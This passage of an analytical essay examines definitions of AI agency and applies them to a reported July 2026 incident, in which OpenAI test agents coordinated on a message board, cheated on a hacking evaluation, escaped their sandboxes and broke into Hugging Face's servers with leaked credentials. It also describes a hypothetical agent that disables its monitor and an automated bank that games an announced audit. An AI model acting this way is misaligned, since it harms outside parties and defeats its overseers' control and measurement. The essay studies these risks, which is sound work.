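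The reply works only while conditions stay roughly the same. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a small change can take a system into situations where its old score is uninformative. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to different parts of the environment. A laboratory that measures a model in a test environment faces this problem when it releases the model.

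### Applying the measures to language models

If MEG is applied to goals about a system's own actions, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, because we can invent a goal of producing those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model against its own text would tell us little. A tester has to choose a goal about something outside the text, such as whether a file still exists or whether an administrator can log in, and then run many alternative policies in a test environment.

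A model may also do poorly on a task either because it lacks the ability or because it isn't using the ability it has. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2025 to separate the two causes by measuring a model's abilities on their own, calculating how well it would do if it used them fully, and comparing this with how well it actually does. Suppose a model can do each of two steps correctly 90 per cent of the time. It should then complete about 81 per cent of tasks that combine them. If it completes only 40 per cent, it probably isn't using its abilities fully, although combining steps may be a separate skill that the testers didn't measure.

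Another approach is to look for goals inside the model. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than guessing. They conclude that a goal doesn't correspond to a unique structure inside a system, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. This is weak evidence about larger models. Researchers found "rabbit" inside Claude 3.5 Haiku by studying the model's activity while it wrote, not its raw weights.

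The best-known measure for language models, the time horizon, is simpler. It is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. Levine reports that on a set of software tasks, this has risen from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours in May 2026. He presents it as a way to track agency without defining a goal or a belief. It is good evidence that models can keep to a task for longer, which bears on long-horizon planning. But the testers supply the goal, and a model that finishes a sixteen-hour task might still stop at once if someone told it to.

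### Profiles in place of a verdict

Other researchers rate a system on several scales instead of looking for a single number. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) split the causal definition into three parts, each of which has levels: producing actions that serve an objective, representing how actions lead to outcomes, and adapting when those relationships change.

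| System | Producing actions | Representing outcomes | Adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Reacts to the current temperature | None | None |
| Self-driving car | Uses an estimate of its own and the road's state | Predicts the effects of steering and braking | Adjusts to conditions |
| Language model | Uses the conversation so far | Knows which answers tend to go with which questions | Adjusts to the conversation |
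| Human | Uses flexible knowledge and beliefs | Imagines what would have happened otherwise | Reconsiders how they learn |

The homeostat passes the causal test but still seems unlike an agent because, as the profile shows, it adapts without representing the results of its actions. The rating of language models is probably out of date for systems with tools, since GPT-6 Astra wrote and checked its own program to predict patrols in an ARC-AGI-3 game.

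Alan Chan and colleagues proposed a profile in 2023 that has had more practical use. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, relied on it to decide which products to include in a public database of AI agents. The profile has four properties, and ARC Prize's tests of Astra show how one might fill it in:

| Property | What it means | Astra in the ARC-AGI-3 games |
|---|---|---|
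| Underspecification | Achieving a goal without exact instructions | High: it worked out the rules and the aim of each game |
| Directness of impact | Affecting the world with little or no human involvement | High inside the games, where it chose its own moves, but the moves changed nothing outside them |
| Goal-directedness | Acting as if pursuing an objective | High for winning the games |
| Long-term planning | Making plans and carrying them out step by step | High within a game, and untested over weeks or months |

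If a company gave the same model access to its servers, only the second rating would have to change immediately. A single score would not show which rating had changed.

Anyone using a profile to make a decision still has to turn it into a yes or no. Casper and colleagues included 67 systems available at the end of 2024 in their survey. They left out products that didn't clearly have more agency than ChatGPT had at the time, and products that did only one kind of job, such as fixing reported faults in code. This is sensible for a survey of general agents, but a safety regulator who also excluded single-purpose products would miss a specialised hacking program. The survey also found that developers had published a safety policy for only 13 of the 67 systems, and results from outside safety tests for only 6. Those figures are nearly two years old, and the industry has changed a great deal since.

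Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, gives another list of four properties: persistence, autonomy, goal-directedness and work in open environments. He admits that some ordinary software has all of these to some extent, such as a program that monitors a group of servers and restores the settings its engineers chose. Foster sees a deeper difference in that this program carries out a fixed policy, whereas a modern AI agent works out a new course of action after somebody gives it a goal. The distinction is useful for testers because they can review a fixed policy before anyone uses it but can't list in advance every course of action an agent might work out.

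Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, reject all such scales. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to each other and to things, differently in different settings, rather than a quantity inside a machine. They also suspect that companies benefit from calling products "agentic", because blame for failures can then fall on the product instead of the people who made it. That warning is a good one, and a law could address it by holding the developer responsible whatever the product's score. But their argument doesn't affect the separate scales much, because whether a system can plan a hundred steps ahead, or can delete a customer's files without asking, doesn't depend on whether anybody calls it an agent.

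### A mouse's score and a monitor that gets in the way

The proposals cover the five risk-relevant properties very unevenly.

| Proposal | Persistent goal pursuit | Long-horizon planning | Strategic awareness | Generality | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent or device (Orseau and colleagues) | Only for goals on the list | Only if a listed goal is distant | No | No | No |
| Causal test (Kenton and colleagues) | Partly, since the system must change a method that stops working | No | Only if testers change how people supervise the system | No | No |
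| MEG (MacDermott and colleagues) | For the goal supplied | If the outcome is far ahead | No | No | Only whether the system can affect the outcome at all |
| Chan and colleagues' profile | Partly, without resistance to correction | Yes | No | Partly | Partly, through directness of impact |

Testers could fill some of the gaps by choosing what to measure. They might use MEG to find out whether a coding agent opposes being monitored. Suppose the agent can turn off a monitoring program before each of 100 tasks. In 50 of them, the monitor blocks something the agent needs, and in the other 50, turning it off only wastes time. The agent turns off the monitor in all 50 tasks where it blocks something and in none of the others.

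This agent scores 0 bits for the goal of having the monitor off, because it turns the monitor off half the time, just as a coin toss would. It scores 1 bit per task, the maximum, for the goal of finishing its tasks quickly. A tester who measured only hostility to monitoring would find none. The agent isn't hostile, but it removes its overseers' view of its work whenever that helps, as Carlsmith predicts in his argument about power. Testers could detect this behaviour with the causal test. If they changed the monitor so that it no longer blocked anything, the agent would stop turning it off, and they would learn that it had been doing so to finish its tasks quickly.

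## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a test of every definition

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers because they expected to find something there that would help them pass a test. Hundreds of agents took part, so before applying any definition of agency, we have to decide whether to apply it to one agent, all of them together, or the model they ran on.

### What happened

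According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company was measuring how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. Each agent ran in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards so the results would reflect the models' full ability.

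Many of the tasks were probably impossible, though not by design. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and agents stuck on such tasks began to look for ways to cheat. Some discovered that they could leave messages for each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR is a research organisation that tests AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and wrote to themselves.

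The main events were these:

- On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for ideas. Within hours, more than 50 agents were using the board, and they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the task.
- On 9 July, the first agent gave its notes to another that had the same task and a larger budget. The second agent began to assign work to others, and hundreds eventually took part in its projects.
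- On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the internet.
- On 11 July, agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and by the afternoon nearly every agent on the board had joined in.
- Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR couldn't determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.
- On 20 July, OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible.

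By then, the agents had run commands on 41 of the machines that process data for Hugging Face's site and downloaded four private code repositories.

### Why agents that had the answer kept going

The agents could produce a valid flag within hours, but they spent days looking for a way to fool a scorer. According to their written reasoning, they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained through the intended flaw. They hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier runs that would reveal how the scorer worked. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, and METR concluded that the agents could have passed by handing in the flag.

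METR also classified the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts. Twenty-five cited an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help other agents. Information about the scorer was the main motive for roughly 60 of the 100, and solutions or records for about 30. OpenAI's account instead describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online.

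I find METR's account more convincing, since many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. But the exact numbers are uncertain, because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did the classifying, and the investigators had no time to check its work in detail. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

### Three candidates for the agent

Both investigations use "agent" for a single running copy of a model, in its harness, with one task and one continuous record of its work. We could instead treat the group as the agent, meaning all the copies that used the board and the messages they left there. Or the agent could be the combination of model and harness, which OpenAI can start as many times as it likes. The boundary between agent and environment depends on this choice. For example, a message from another copy is an observation for a single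 copy but an internal event for the group.

Some copies behaved as if they were parts of something larger. They volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the others could learn about the scorer from the results. One had a very large budget left and hesitated to give up its chance of passing. After others urged it on, it wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This is hard to explain if each copy is an agent whose goal is to pass its own task, but it makes sense if the group is the agent, as a worker bee's death can make sense for the hive.

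However, many of the volunteers thought they had already ruined their chances, because their transcripts showed that they had seen the flag illegitimately, so they had little to lose by volunteering. The copy that invented one type of experiment thought its own flag would probably pass, and it cancelled its experiment to protect its result minutes before submitting.

Evidence from OpenAI also supports treating the model and its harness as a unit. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model breaks into systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the harness and standing instructions used in OpenAI's products could cut that rate by more than 99%. OpenAI has an interest in its products looking safe, and somebody should check whether the result holds when hundreds of other copies are encouraging the model to join them.

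### Four definitions at three levels

| Definition | One copy | The group | The model with its harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks | Yes, it weighs options in writing before it acts | Disputed, since members reasoned with each other but nothing reasoned for all of them | Only through its copies |
| Is intelligent | Yes, it solves hard and unfamiliar problems | Yes, it did things that no copy could do alone | Yes, test scores describe this level |
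| Observes and acts in a loop | Yes, each result changes its next action | Yes, one member's result changed what hundreds did next | Only when running, or slowly through training |
| Returns to its state or course | To its course, but not always to its own survival | Partly, since it could lose members but not all its coordinators | No, OpenAI has to restart it |

A single copy counts as an agent under all four definitions, with a reservation about homeostasis. The observation–action loop is the simplest case, because a copy runs a command, receives the result and chooses the next command. The copies' thinking is also unusually well documented. Davidson required a reason to cause the action it explains, and the false belief about the scorer seems to have caused the agents' behaviour. Without that belief, a copy that wanted to pass and held a valid flag would presumably have submitted the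 flag.

How intelligent the group seems depends on how we judge intelligence. METR thinks the copies together reached milestones that even a very long-lived copy probably couldn't have reached alone. For example, a copy stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't see how the scorer treats the answer, but it can arrange for other copies to find out. By Legg and Hutter's standard, which is success at a goal, a simple program that submitted the flag immediately would have done better than the group, which spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist.

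**Whether the group thinks** depends partly on how we interpret exchanges like this one. A copy found that it could send email and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It put the idea to the board and asked for consent or a veto. Another copy objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person), and the first dropped the idea. Between them, the two copies considered an action, raised an objection and reached a decision. The group could also correct mistakes. An early theory was that a lack of memory caused the copies' environments to keep resetting without warning, and the copies abandoned it after several reported counterexamples.

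Other episodes look much less like thought. One copy proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody answered. Copies also overwrote each other's work and complained about it. An instrumentalist about beliefs and desires could still say that the group thought, because attributing aims to it helps to predict what it would do. For example, one could predict that most copies would switch to a more promising way to learn about the scorer if somebody posted one, as most did on 11 July. A realist could reply that all the reasoning METR read happened inside individual copies, and that a record of their exchanges doesn't show that the group has a mind.

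**Whether the group restores itself** is easier to test, because the group was disrupted several times. OpenAI wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, while dealing with a security problem the agents had caused, and newly launched agents had created another by 8 July. The mass stoppage on 12 July did more damage, ending the runs of all eleven copies that METR's analysis ranked as the most important coordinators, and the attack on Hugging Face faded. But a new coordinator was active on 13 July, when the remaining copies went back to attacking OpenAI's own systems. A later wave of copies found the board and adopted its conventions. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, copies of a different model used material the earlier ones had left behind to regain control of an internal system.

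The activity returned, but the group couldn't produce the members it needed, which OpenAI supplied by launching more tests. By Barandiaran and colleagues' standard, this separates the group from a bacterium, which makes its own parts. Flint's definition doesn't require a system to make its own parts, so the whole research environment, including the staff who launched the tests, could count as a system that tended to return to having a message board.

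Individual copies partly met the fourth definition. They kept returning to the problem of passing, but some accepted the end of their own runs, so a tester who looked only for self-preservation would have underestimated them.

The model with its harness did nothing to restore itself. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model, and there is no sign that the stored weights could respond. But the model was part of a slower loop, in which training on its actions shaped its later behaviour. Agents in earlier training runs had found unauthorised ways to communicate, and training had sometimes rewarded the results. OpenAI thinks this made the agents more likely to create a message board in July.

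### Which risk-relevant properties were present

The evidence for persistent goal pursuit is strong if persistence means continuing despite obstacles. OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on a task, and that those with more time to reason were more likely to use the message board. The group carried the same aims from one copy to the next. But if OpenAI's later experiments are right, the model's persistence depended heavily on its harness and instructions.

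There is much less evidence about resistance to correction, because nobody told the copies to stop during the attack. When Hugging Face withdrew their access, one copy mistook the error message for a sign that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. Another posted on the board that the route was closed. Copies often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks that blocked their next step, but METR found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people.

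The planning horizon was long by the standards of current AI systems. Some copies worked for days, and the main coordinator divided the problem of the scorer into several projects and appointed other copies to lead them. The group could plan beyond the life of a single copy because its notes survived. Still, many copies joined the attack with only a vague hope of finding something useful, so the 700 copies weren't all following a single detailed plan.

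Strategic awareness was uneven at both levels. The copies could tell that they were in a test, that other copies existed and that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another recognised the attack as malicious and declined to take part. But their most important belief about their overseers was false, and some copies also thought, apparently without good reason, that Hugging Face's servers might be hosting part of the test. With more accurate beliefs, they would probably have done less harm on this occasion, because they could have cheated quietly and left Hugging Face alone. Better awareness helps a system achieve its goals, and whether that increases the harm depends on what those goals are.

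Generality is easier to establish. The copies found security flaws, wrote software, organised teams, and introduced digital signatures after one copy accidentally impersonated another. The group had the same range of abilities as each copy, but could divide the work among its members.

The levels differ most in reach. A single copy was supposed to have almost none, but once it joined the group it could use every password and tool that any member had posted. The reach of the model with its harness depends on where somebody starts it. In a customer's product, it would have access to whatever the customer had connected. A company that measured the reach of one isolated copy would therefore miss the access a copy could gain from the group or from a customer's product.

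### A goal that came from other AI systems

Levine cites this incident against the view that software's goals always belong to its user. He writes that hundreds of agents took on the goal of hacking the site, and that this goal was "supplied by another AI agent and not by any human".

He is right that no human asked for the attack, since the instructions told each copy to use only the specified flaw. But "another AI agent" oversimplifies how it began. One copy wondered whether anybody had Hugging Face credentials, another found some and later discovered a way in, and a third dropped its own project to organise the attack. METR's figures also suggest that most copies didn't take on a new final goal, but were already trying to pass and found a new way to do so through the message board. Only a quarter of the 100 joiners cited an assignment or a division of labour.

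This is still a problem for definitions that assign every goal to the user, because OpenAI wanted to measure its models' abilities and the attack made that measurement worse. Counting other copies as the users doesn't solve the problem, because those copies were software too, and treating them as users concedes that software can have goals of its own. The only other option is to say that 700 copies attacked Hugging Face for no purpose, which makes their behaviour much harder to predict. Willison's definition avoids the problem because it leaves open who sets the goal.

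Definitions that locate the goal inside one system have a different problem. A tester who examined a copy at launch would have found no interest in attacking Hugging Face, because the copy acquired that interest by reading the board. Removing the copy that first suggested looking for credentials wouldn't have removed the goal once hundreds of others had read about it. A measure such as MEG could detect the goal only if somebody applied it after the copies had begun to communicate and thought to test for a goal involving Hugging Face.

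OpenAI describes the messages as having caused models to "deviate from their goal". If so, each message was a perturbation, and a copy that joined the attack had failed to return to its goal. Under the fourth definition, the most agent-like copy would then be the one that declined. But if the goal was simply to pass, the copies that joined were still pursuing it by another route. We would therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same transcripts, depending on whether we took the goal from OpenAI's instructions or from what the copies did.

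The practical worry is that a copy may follow a stranger's request. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents in certain settings, and one of its researchers suggested to METR that this training might explain why the models accepted assignments. An outsider with access to the board might also have been able to give them assignments. OpenAI now plans to train its models to resist manipulation through unverified channels. To check whether this training works, testers could leave a copy a message that asks for something outside its task and see whether it complies.

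### Could a badly designed test explain it?

A sceptic could describe the whole incident without the word "agent". On this account, OpenAI gave persistent software impossible tasks, switched off its safeguards and ran it on a network with security holes, and the software then did what training had rewarded. Several commentators come close to this view. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) stresses gaps in monitoring and governance, and Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) presents the event as an accident. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own investigation as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

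Much of the evidence supports the sceptic. Only 22 per cent of the tasks were in the unsolved set, but OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from it. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Staff also had a warning on 27 June, when a security alert led them to agents using an earlier message board, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concentrates on such missed warnings. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since added would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. With better tasks and faster action, the attack might not have happened.

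But most software doesn't attack another company when it's given an impossible task. A payroll program that can't find a file reports an error and stops. The security holes explain how the copies could leave their environments, but not why they tried to, or why so many changed direction when one of them found a more promising route. The behaviour also wasn't limited to one faulty test. In May, agents in training had looked for forbidden routes to the internet when they couldn't get the files they needed for ordinary tasks, one of which involved a spreadsheet. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common over part of the research model's training.

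The 93 per cent figure shows that the impossible tasks mattered, as the sceptic says. It also shows that the copies' behaviour depended on whether they had a legitimate way to succeed, much as the causal test for agents would predict. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because the unsolved tasks differed from the others in more than one way. OpenAI could run one by giving some copies an impossible task and others a repaired but otherwise identical version.

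A sceptic can avoid the word "agent", but it is much harder to explain the attack without referring to aims and beliefs. A reader commenting on an investigator's post on the blog Planned Obsolescence proposed a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task. That may be right, but it still explains the attack by a goal. To explain why copies with a valid flag went on to attack Hugging Face, we also need to refer to their false belief about the scorer. Even the monitoring that OpenAI says would have caught them works partly by reading their reasoning for signs of what they are about to do.

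## Firms, markets and evolution as powerful systems without a single mind

The agents that attacked Hugging Face formed a coordinated group within days. Firms and markets have combined people's efforts for centuries, and natural selection has shaped living things for billions of years, without a single mind directing the whole. All three have changed the world far more than any AI agent has, so they are a good test of a definition meant to identify dangerous systems.

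### Three systems and four definitions

Suppose frost destroys part of Brazil's coffee crop, and a chain of cafés loses its usual supplier. The firm's buyers look for beans elsewhere, its managers argue about raising prices, and the board approves a plan. The coffee market also responds, but nobody plans its response. The price rises, some drinkers switch to tea, and growers in Vietnam plant more coffee because of the higher price, even if they haven't heard about the frost.

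Natural selection doesn't need anybody to decide anything. Organisms vary, some leave more offspring than others, and their traits become more common. Suppose a patient carries a billion bacteria, ten of which happen to resist an antibiotic. If the drug halves the ordinary bacteria every hour while the resistant ones double, the resistant ones are in the majority after 14 hours:

10⁹ ÷ 2¹⁴ ≈ 61,000 ordinary bacteria, and 10 × 2¹⁴ ≈ 164,000 resistant ones.

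The treatment fails even though nothing in the population predicted it or planned a way round it.

| Definition | Firm | Market | Natural selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks | Disputed, since its staff reason and then settle on one decision | No, since traders reason only about their own trades | No |
| Is intelligent | Yes, it solves many kinds of problem and learns | Yes if we judge by results, though it has no goal of its own to score | Yes if we judge by results, no if we judge by efficient learning |
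| Observes and acts in a loop | Yes | Loosely, since prices change what people do and their trades change prices | Loosely, since organisms change their surroundings, which then favour different organisms |
| Returns to its state or course | Yes, it replaces staff and suppliers and goes on seeking profit | Often, but a panic can drive it further away | Only while the surroundings stay the same |

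The firm comes closest to meeting all four criteria, but whether it thinks depends on the old question of whether a firm can have beliefs. A firm can publish a sales forecast that none of its managers believes. An instrumentalist could call the forecast the firm's belief if it predicts the firm's spending, while a realist would say that only the managers have beliefs.

Natural selection seems intelligent if judged by its results, which include eyes and wings. But it would score very poorly on Chollet's measure, which rewards learning from little experience, because it produced those results by discarding nearly all the variants that arose.

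The firm also has all five risk-relevant properties, although people supply most of them. It can plan years ahead, and its lawyers study the officials who regulate it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the example of the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its wealth to influence government policy and public attitudes. Markets and natural selection have enormous reach but no plan.

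### One ant colony, or thousands of ants

Observers can disagree even about how many agents a system contains. In many species, an ant that finds food lays a scent trail on its way home. Other ants follow strong trails and strengthen them, while trails to food that has run out evaporate. If somebody moves the food, the colony's traffic shifts to the new place, although each ant follows the same simple rules as before.

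Specialists in different fields could describe an ant colony differently, and each description predicts something the others leave out. An economist could call it a market of thousands of agents, in which scent works like a price and draws labour to the richest food sources. A biologist could call it a single organism, since most workers never reproduce and will die to defend the nest. A cognitive scientist might call it one information-processing system that stores part of its memory in scent trails, which hold information that no single ant has.

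Abel and colleagues would expect this, since they hold that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame. The choice of frame matters in practice if we replace the ants with AI programs that run a company. Someone who examined the company alone might correctly find that it obeyed the law and rewarded its shareholders. Examining it together with fifty competitors might also reveal that all of them were dropping safety checks because the others had.

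The law often avoids the problem by choosing a level, treating a company as one legal person however many people work there. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers a similar approach for AI agents, using human-owned entities that it calls A-corps. This could give an injured customer somebody to sue without settling how many agents were involved.

### Flint's case for concern without agents

Disputes about counting agents would matter less if the case for worrying about AI didn't depend on agents at all. Alex Flint tries to make such a case in *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists*, a 2021 essay that uses as few assumptions as possible. His argument has four main premises:

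1. Every powerful system that people have built so far depends on people as components. If everyone who works in the courts disappeared, nobody would serve a summons. Google's search engine answers each query automatically, but people maintain its software, data centres and power supply. The Curiosity rover does a few things on Mars by itself, but it influences the future only because people use its data.
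2. AI may soon make it possible to build powerful systems that don't need people as components.
3. People can improve such systems at every level. Engineers have improved aeroplanes and phones by trial and error, but they can't tinker with human minds in this way, so part of every powerful system has stayed much the same. Without that limit, the systems will probably grow more powerful over years or decades, and so will the people who use them.
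4. Rapid gains in human power have historically increased existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. People are far more able to destroy themselves now than they were a few thousand years ago. Flint leaves AI out of this comparison so that he doesn't assume what he is trying to prove.

Agency would normally enter after the third premise, the point at which the AI in Carlsmith's argument makes plans to gain power over people. Flint looks instead at the period before anyone loses power. People might hold their new power for a few minutes before a self-improving AI takes it, for decades before they lose it to a web of AI services, or forever. In every case they first become much more powerful, which is enough for the fourth premise to apply. The system could be a goal-seeking program, an automated government department or a computer copy of a human mind.

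The physicist Nielsen (2025) argues similarly in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger is the raw power superintelligence would give people, along with easier access to dangerous technologies. He thinks many people wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk because they find a rogue AI implausible. An argument like Flint's could persuade some of them because it doesn't require the AI to rebel.

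### Weak points in the minimal argument

The historical premise is the weakest. Flint compares the present with a time several thousand years ago, which supports the claim that more power has brought more risk but is little evidence on whether rapid gains are worse than slow ones. Much of the increase in risk comes from a few technologies, above all nuclear weapons, while sanitation and printing made people more powerful without bringing extinction noticeably closer. Some gains, such as the ability to detect asteroids, reduce existential risk. Flint grants exceptions and claims only that risk rises by default, but we can't work out how large the risk from AI is from a default based on one history.

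The premise about human components is also an odd dividing line. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so while relying on OpenAI's engineers and on the people who kept the power stations running. Anyone watching only for AI systems that could manage without people would have missed them. Dependence on people matters more for whether a disaster can be stopped. A data centre that needs electricians will eventually fail if they all walk out, though Flint is right that the people inside a system usually have no power to shut it down.

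Flint adds that nobody was managing the transition. In 2021, machine learning seemed to be spreading exactly as fast as supply and demand would predict. If nuclear weapons had spread at that rate, few people would have assumed humanity had carefully chosen the rate. The premise that nobody is in charge is easier to overturn than the others, because a single effective agreement to slow down would make it false.

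Even if all its premises are true, the argument is a better reason to pay attention to AI than to take any particular precaution. It applies equally to a model that answers biology questions and to a network of automated factories, so a tester can't use it to choose between them.

### Critch's production web

Flint doesn't commit himself to any account of how people would lose their new power. The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes one mechanism in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). His main story goes roughly as follows:

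1. Companies adopt software that does most of a manager's job, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind.
2. The automated companies can make deals faster with each other than with anyone else. Those in construction, materials, utilities and manufacturing form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.
3. The web sells people excellent goods at very low prices, so courts that look for harm to consumers find none.
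4. Countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones, and relax their rules.
5. The web gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't. By then, people depend on it too heavily to stop it.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that keep up by automating themselves, but the ending is the same. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue whoever carries out each step. A group of friends walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. Anyone can lead, and a friend who wanders off will catch up with the rest. It may be easier to keep one friend away from the restaurant by persuading the whole group to go elsewhere than by persuading that friend alone. Similarly, shutting down one reckless AI company may achieve little if a competitor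 takes over its customers.

Competition keeps the economy as a whole automating, because a company that slows down to check its software loses business to one that doesn't. This process looks like an agent by the fourth definition, because it recovers from disturbances. Critch rejects this way of speaking as more confusing than helpful.

A reviewer of Critch's post objects that real economies aren't so efficient, since large companies can waste money for years and customers can turn against automation. A small calculation supports the objection. Suppose two automated companies start at the same size, and one grows by 10 per cent a year while the other spends a little on protecting people and grows by 9.9 per cent. After twenty years, the second is only about 2 per cent smaller. Critch's story therefore depends on contests that a company can lose through a slight delay, such as contracts that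 go to whoever replies first.

It is also unclear why programs that faithfully served their shareholders would let those shareholders run out of water. Perhaps each board tells its program to consult the board less often because rival boards have done so and none can persuade the others to stop. If a board gave up a tenth of its remaining decisions every year, it would make only about 12 per cent of them after twenty years, without losing control in any particular year. Better agreements between companies or countries could prevent this failure to cooperate, even if their AI systems stayed the same.

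### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues extend this kind of argument from the economy to culture and government. They argue that large institutions serve people's interests partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people's work. That need gives institutions a reason to keep people healthy and educated however people vote. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60 per cent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If AI does the work, most people lose both their value as workers and the income that made them valuable as customers.

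The example for government is the "rentier state", which lives on something like oil revenue, so it depends less on its citizens' taxes and tends to be less responsive to them. A government that taxed AI companies could end up in the same position, and it could also use AI to replace the soldiers and police who might refuse its orders. In culture, an ideology that ruined its followers used to lose the people who spread it, which limited the damage. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology without human followers.

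Kulveit and colleagues argue that having governments share out the wealth that AI produces would only move the problem, because citizens would come to depend on the state at the same time as the state stopped depending on them. All of these changes could happen without any AI seeking power, and with every AI doing exactly what its owner asked.

The drift could also begin while people still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that workers will compete against teams of people and AI assistants before they compete against AI alone. If those teams work faster, employers may choose them even if their work reflects human values less well.

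Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out organised opposition. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, so a rumour that a bank will fail can cause a run that ruins it. A widely believed warning about AI could likewise lead to strikes, bans or violent conflict long before machines replaced most workers. The comparison with oil also has exceptions, such as Norway, which has a great deal of oil and has remained a democracy.

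The objection is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth. But strikes and protests work because institutions need the people who take part, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to shrink. In a simplified model they present, wages grow at first and collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, many people would have little reason to object when their objections would be most effective. The disagreement is mainly about timing, and past technologies are a poor guide because they never replaced people in nearly every role at once.

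### Why agency still matters for safeguards

Flint still thinks agency is central to solving the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to do what people want, but not to explaining why the problem exists. A second reviewer of Critch's post disagrees, and thinks the biggest dangers do come from agency and that the post distracts from them.

Gradual disempowerment may also lead back to questions about what individual AI systems will do. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) considers laws meant to protect people after they have lost their economic leverage. Somebody has to enforce those laws. If the enforcer is another AI, it matters whether that AI cares about people. If the protection is instead a constraint built into the AI, it is a form of alignment.

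The strongest reason to keep the concept of agency is that deliberate resistance and slow drift call for different safeguards. Suppose an automated bank stops lending to small farms. Its programs may have repeated whichever decisions had earned the most, while the employees who used to make exceptions left one by one. In that case, a regulator could require the bank to let applicants appeal to a human, and announce an audit for the following June. But if the software is trying to expand the bank and can accurately predict what the regulator will do, it could use the announcement to start approving farm loans in time for the audit. The regulator would then need surprise inspections, limits on what the software can access, and a tested way to switch it off.

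Those measures would do little about drift, since a competitor with the same incentives could replace the bank. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that no single agent or event causes gradual loss of control, so much of the work has to come later, in managing how society adopts AI and in meeting people's needs. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and taxing AI revenue to support human participation. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will profit from evading them. A company whose executives fight such limits in court presents both problems, because people are planning its strategy under competitive pressure.

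### Powerful systems that each definition would miss

Natural selection is powerful, but it isn't a false negative for any of the definitions because it has no plans and no awareness of its situation. An automated production web could be a false negative, since its programs would plan ahead and understand human institutions. Someone who defined agents as thinking things might look for a mind that deliberated about the whole web, find none and approve the web. Testers who defined agents by intelligence would have to score the web's programs together, as with Carlsmith's automated chief executive.

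The observation–action loop definition includes both the web and the bank, but it also includes every corner shop that adjusts its orders to its sales. The definition based on recovery from disturbance covers the web as long as competition keeps restoring its growth. It fits gradual disempowerment less well, because the most worrying change there doesn't reverse. If a government gradually stopped responding to its citizens, it would look less like an agent by this standard as it moved further from its old state, even as it became harder for citizens to correct.
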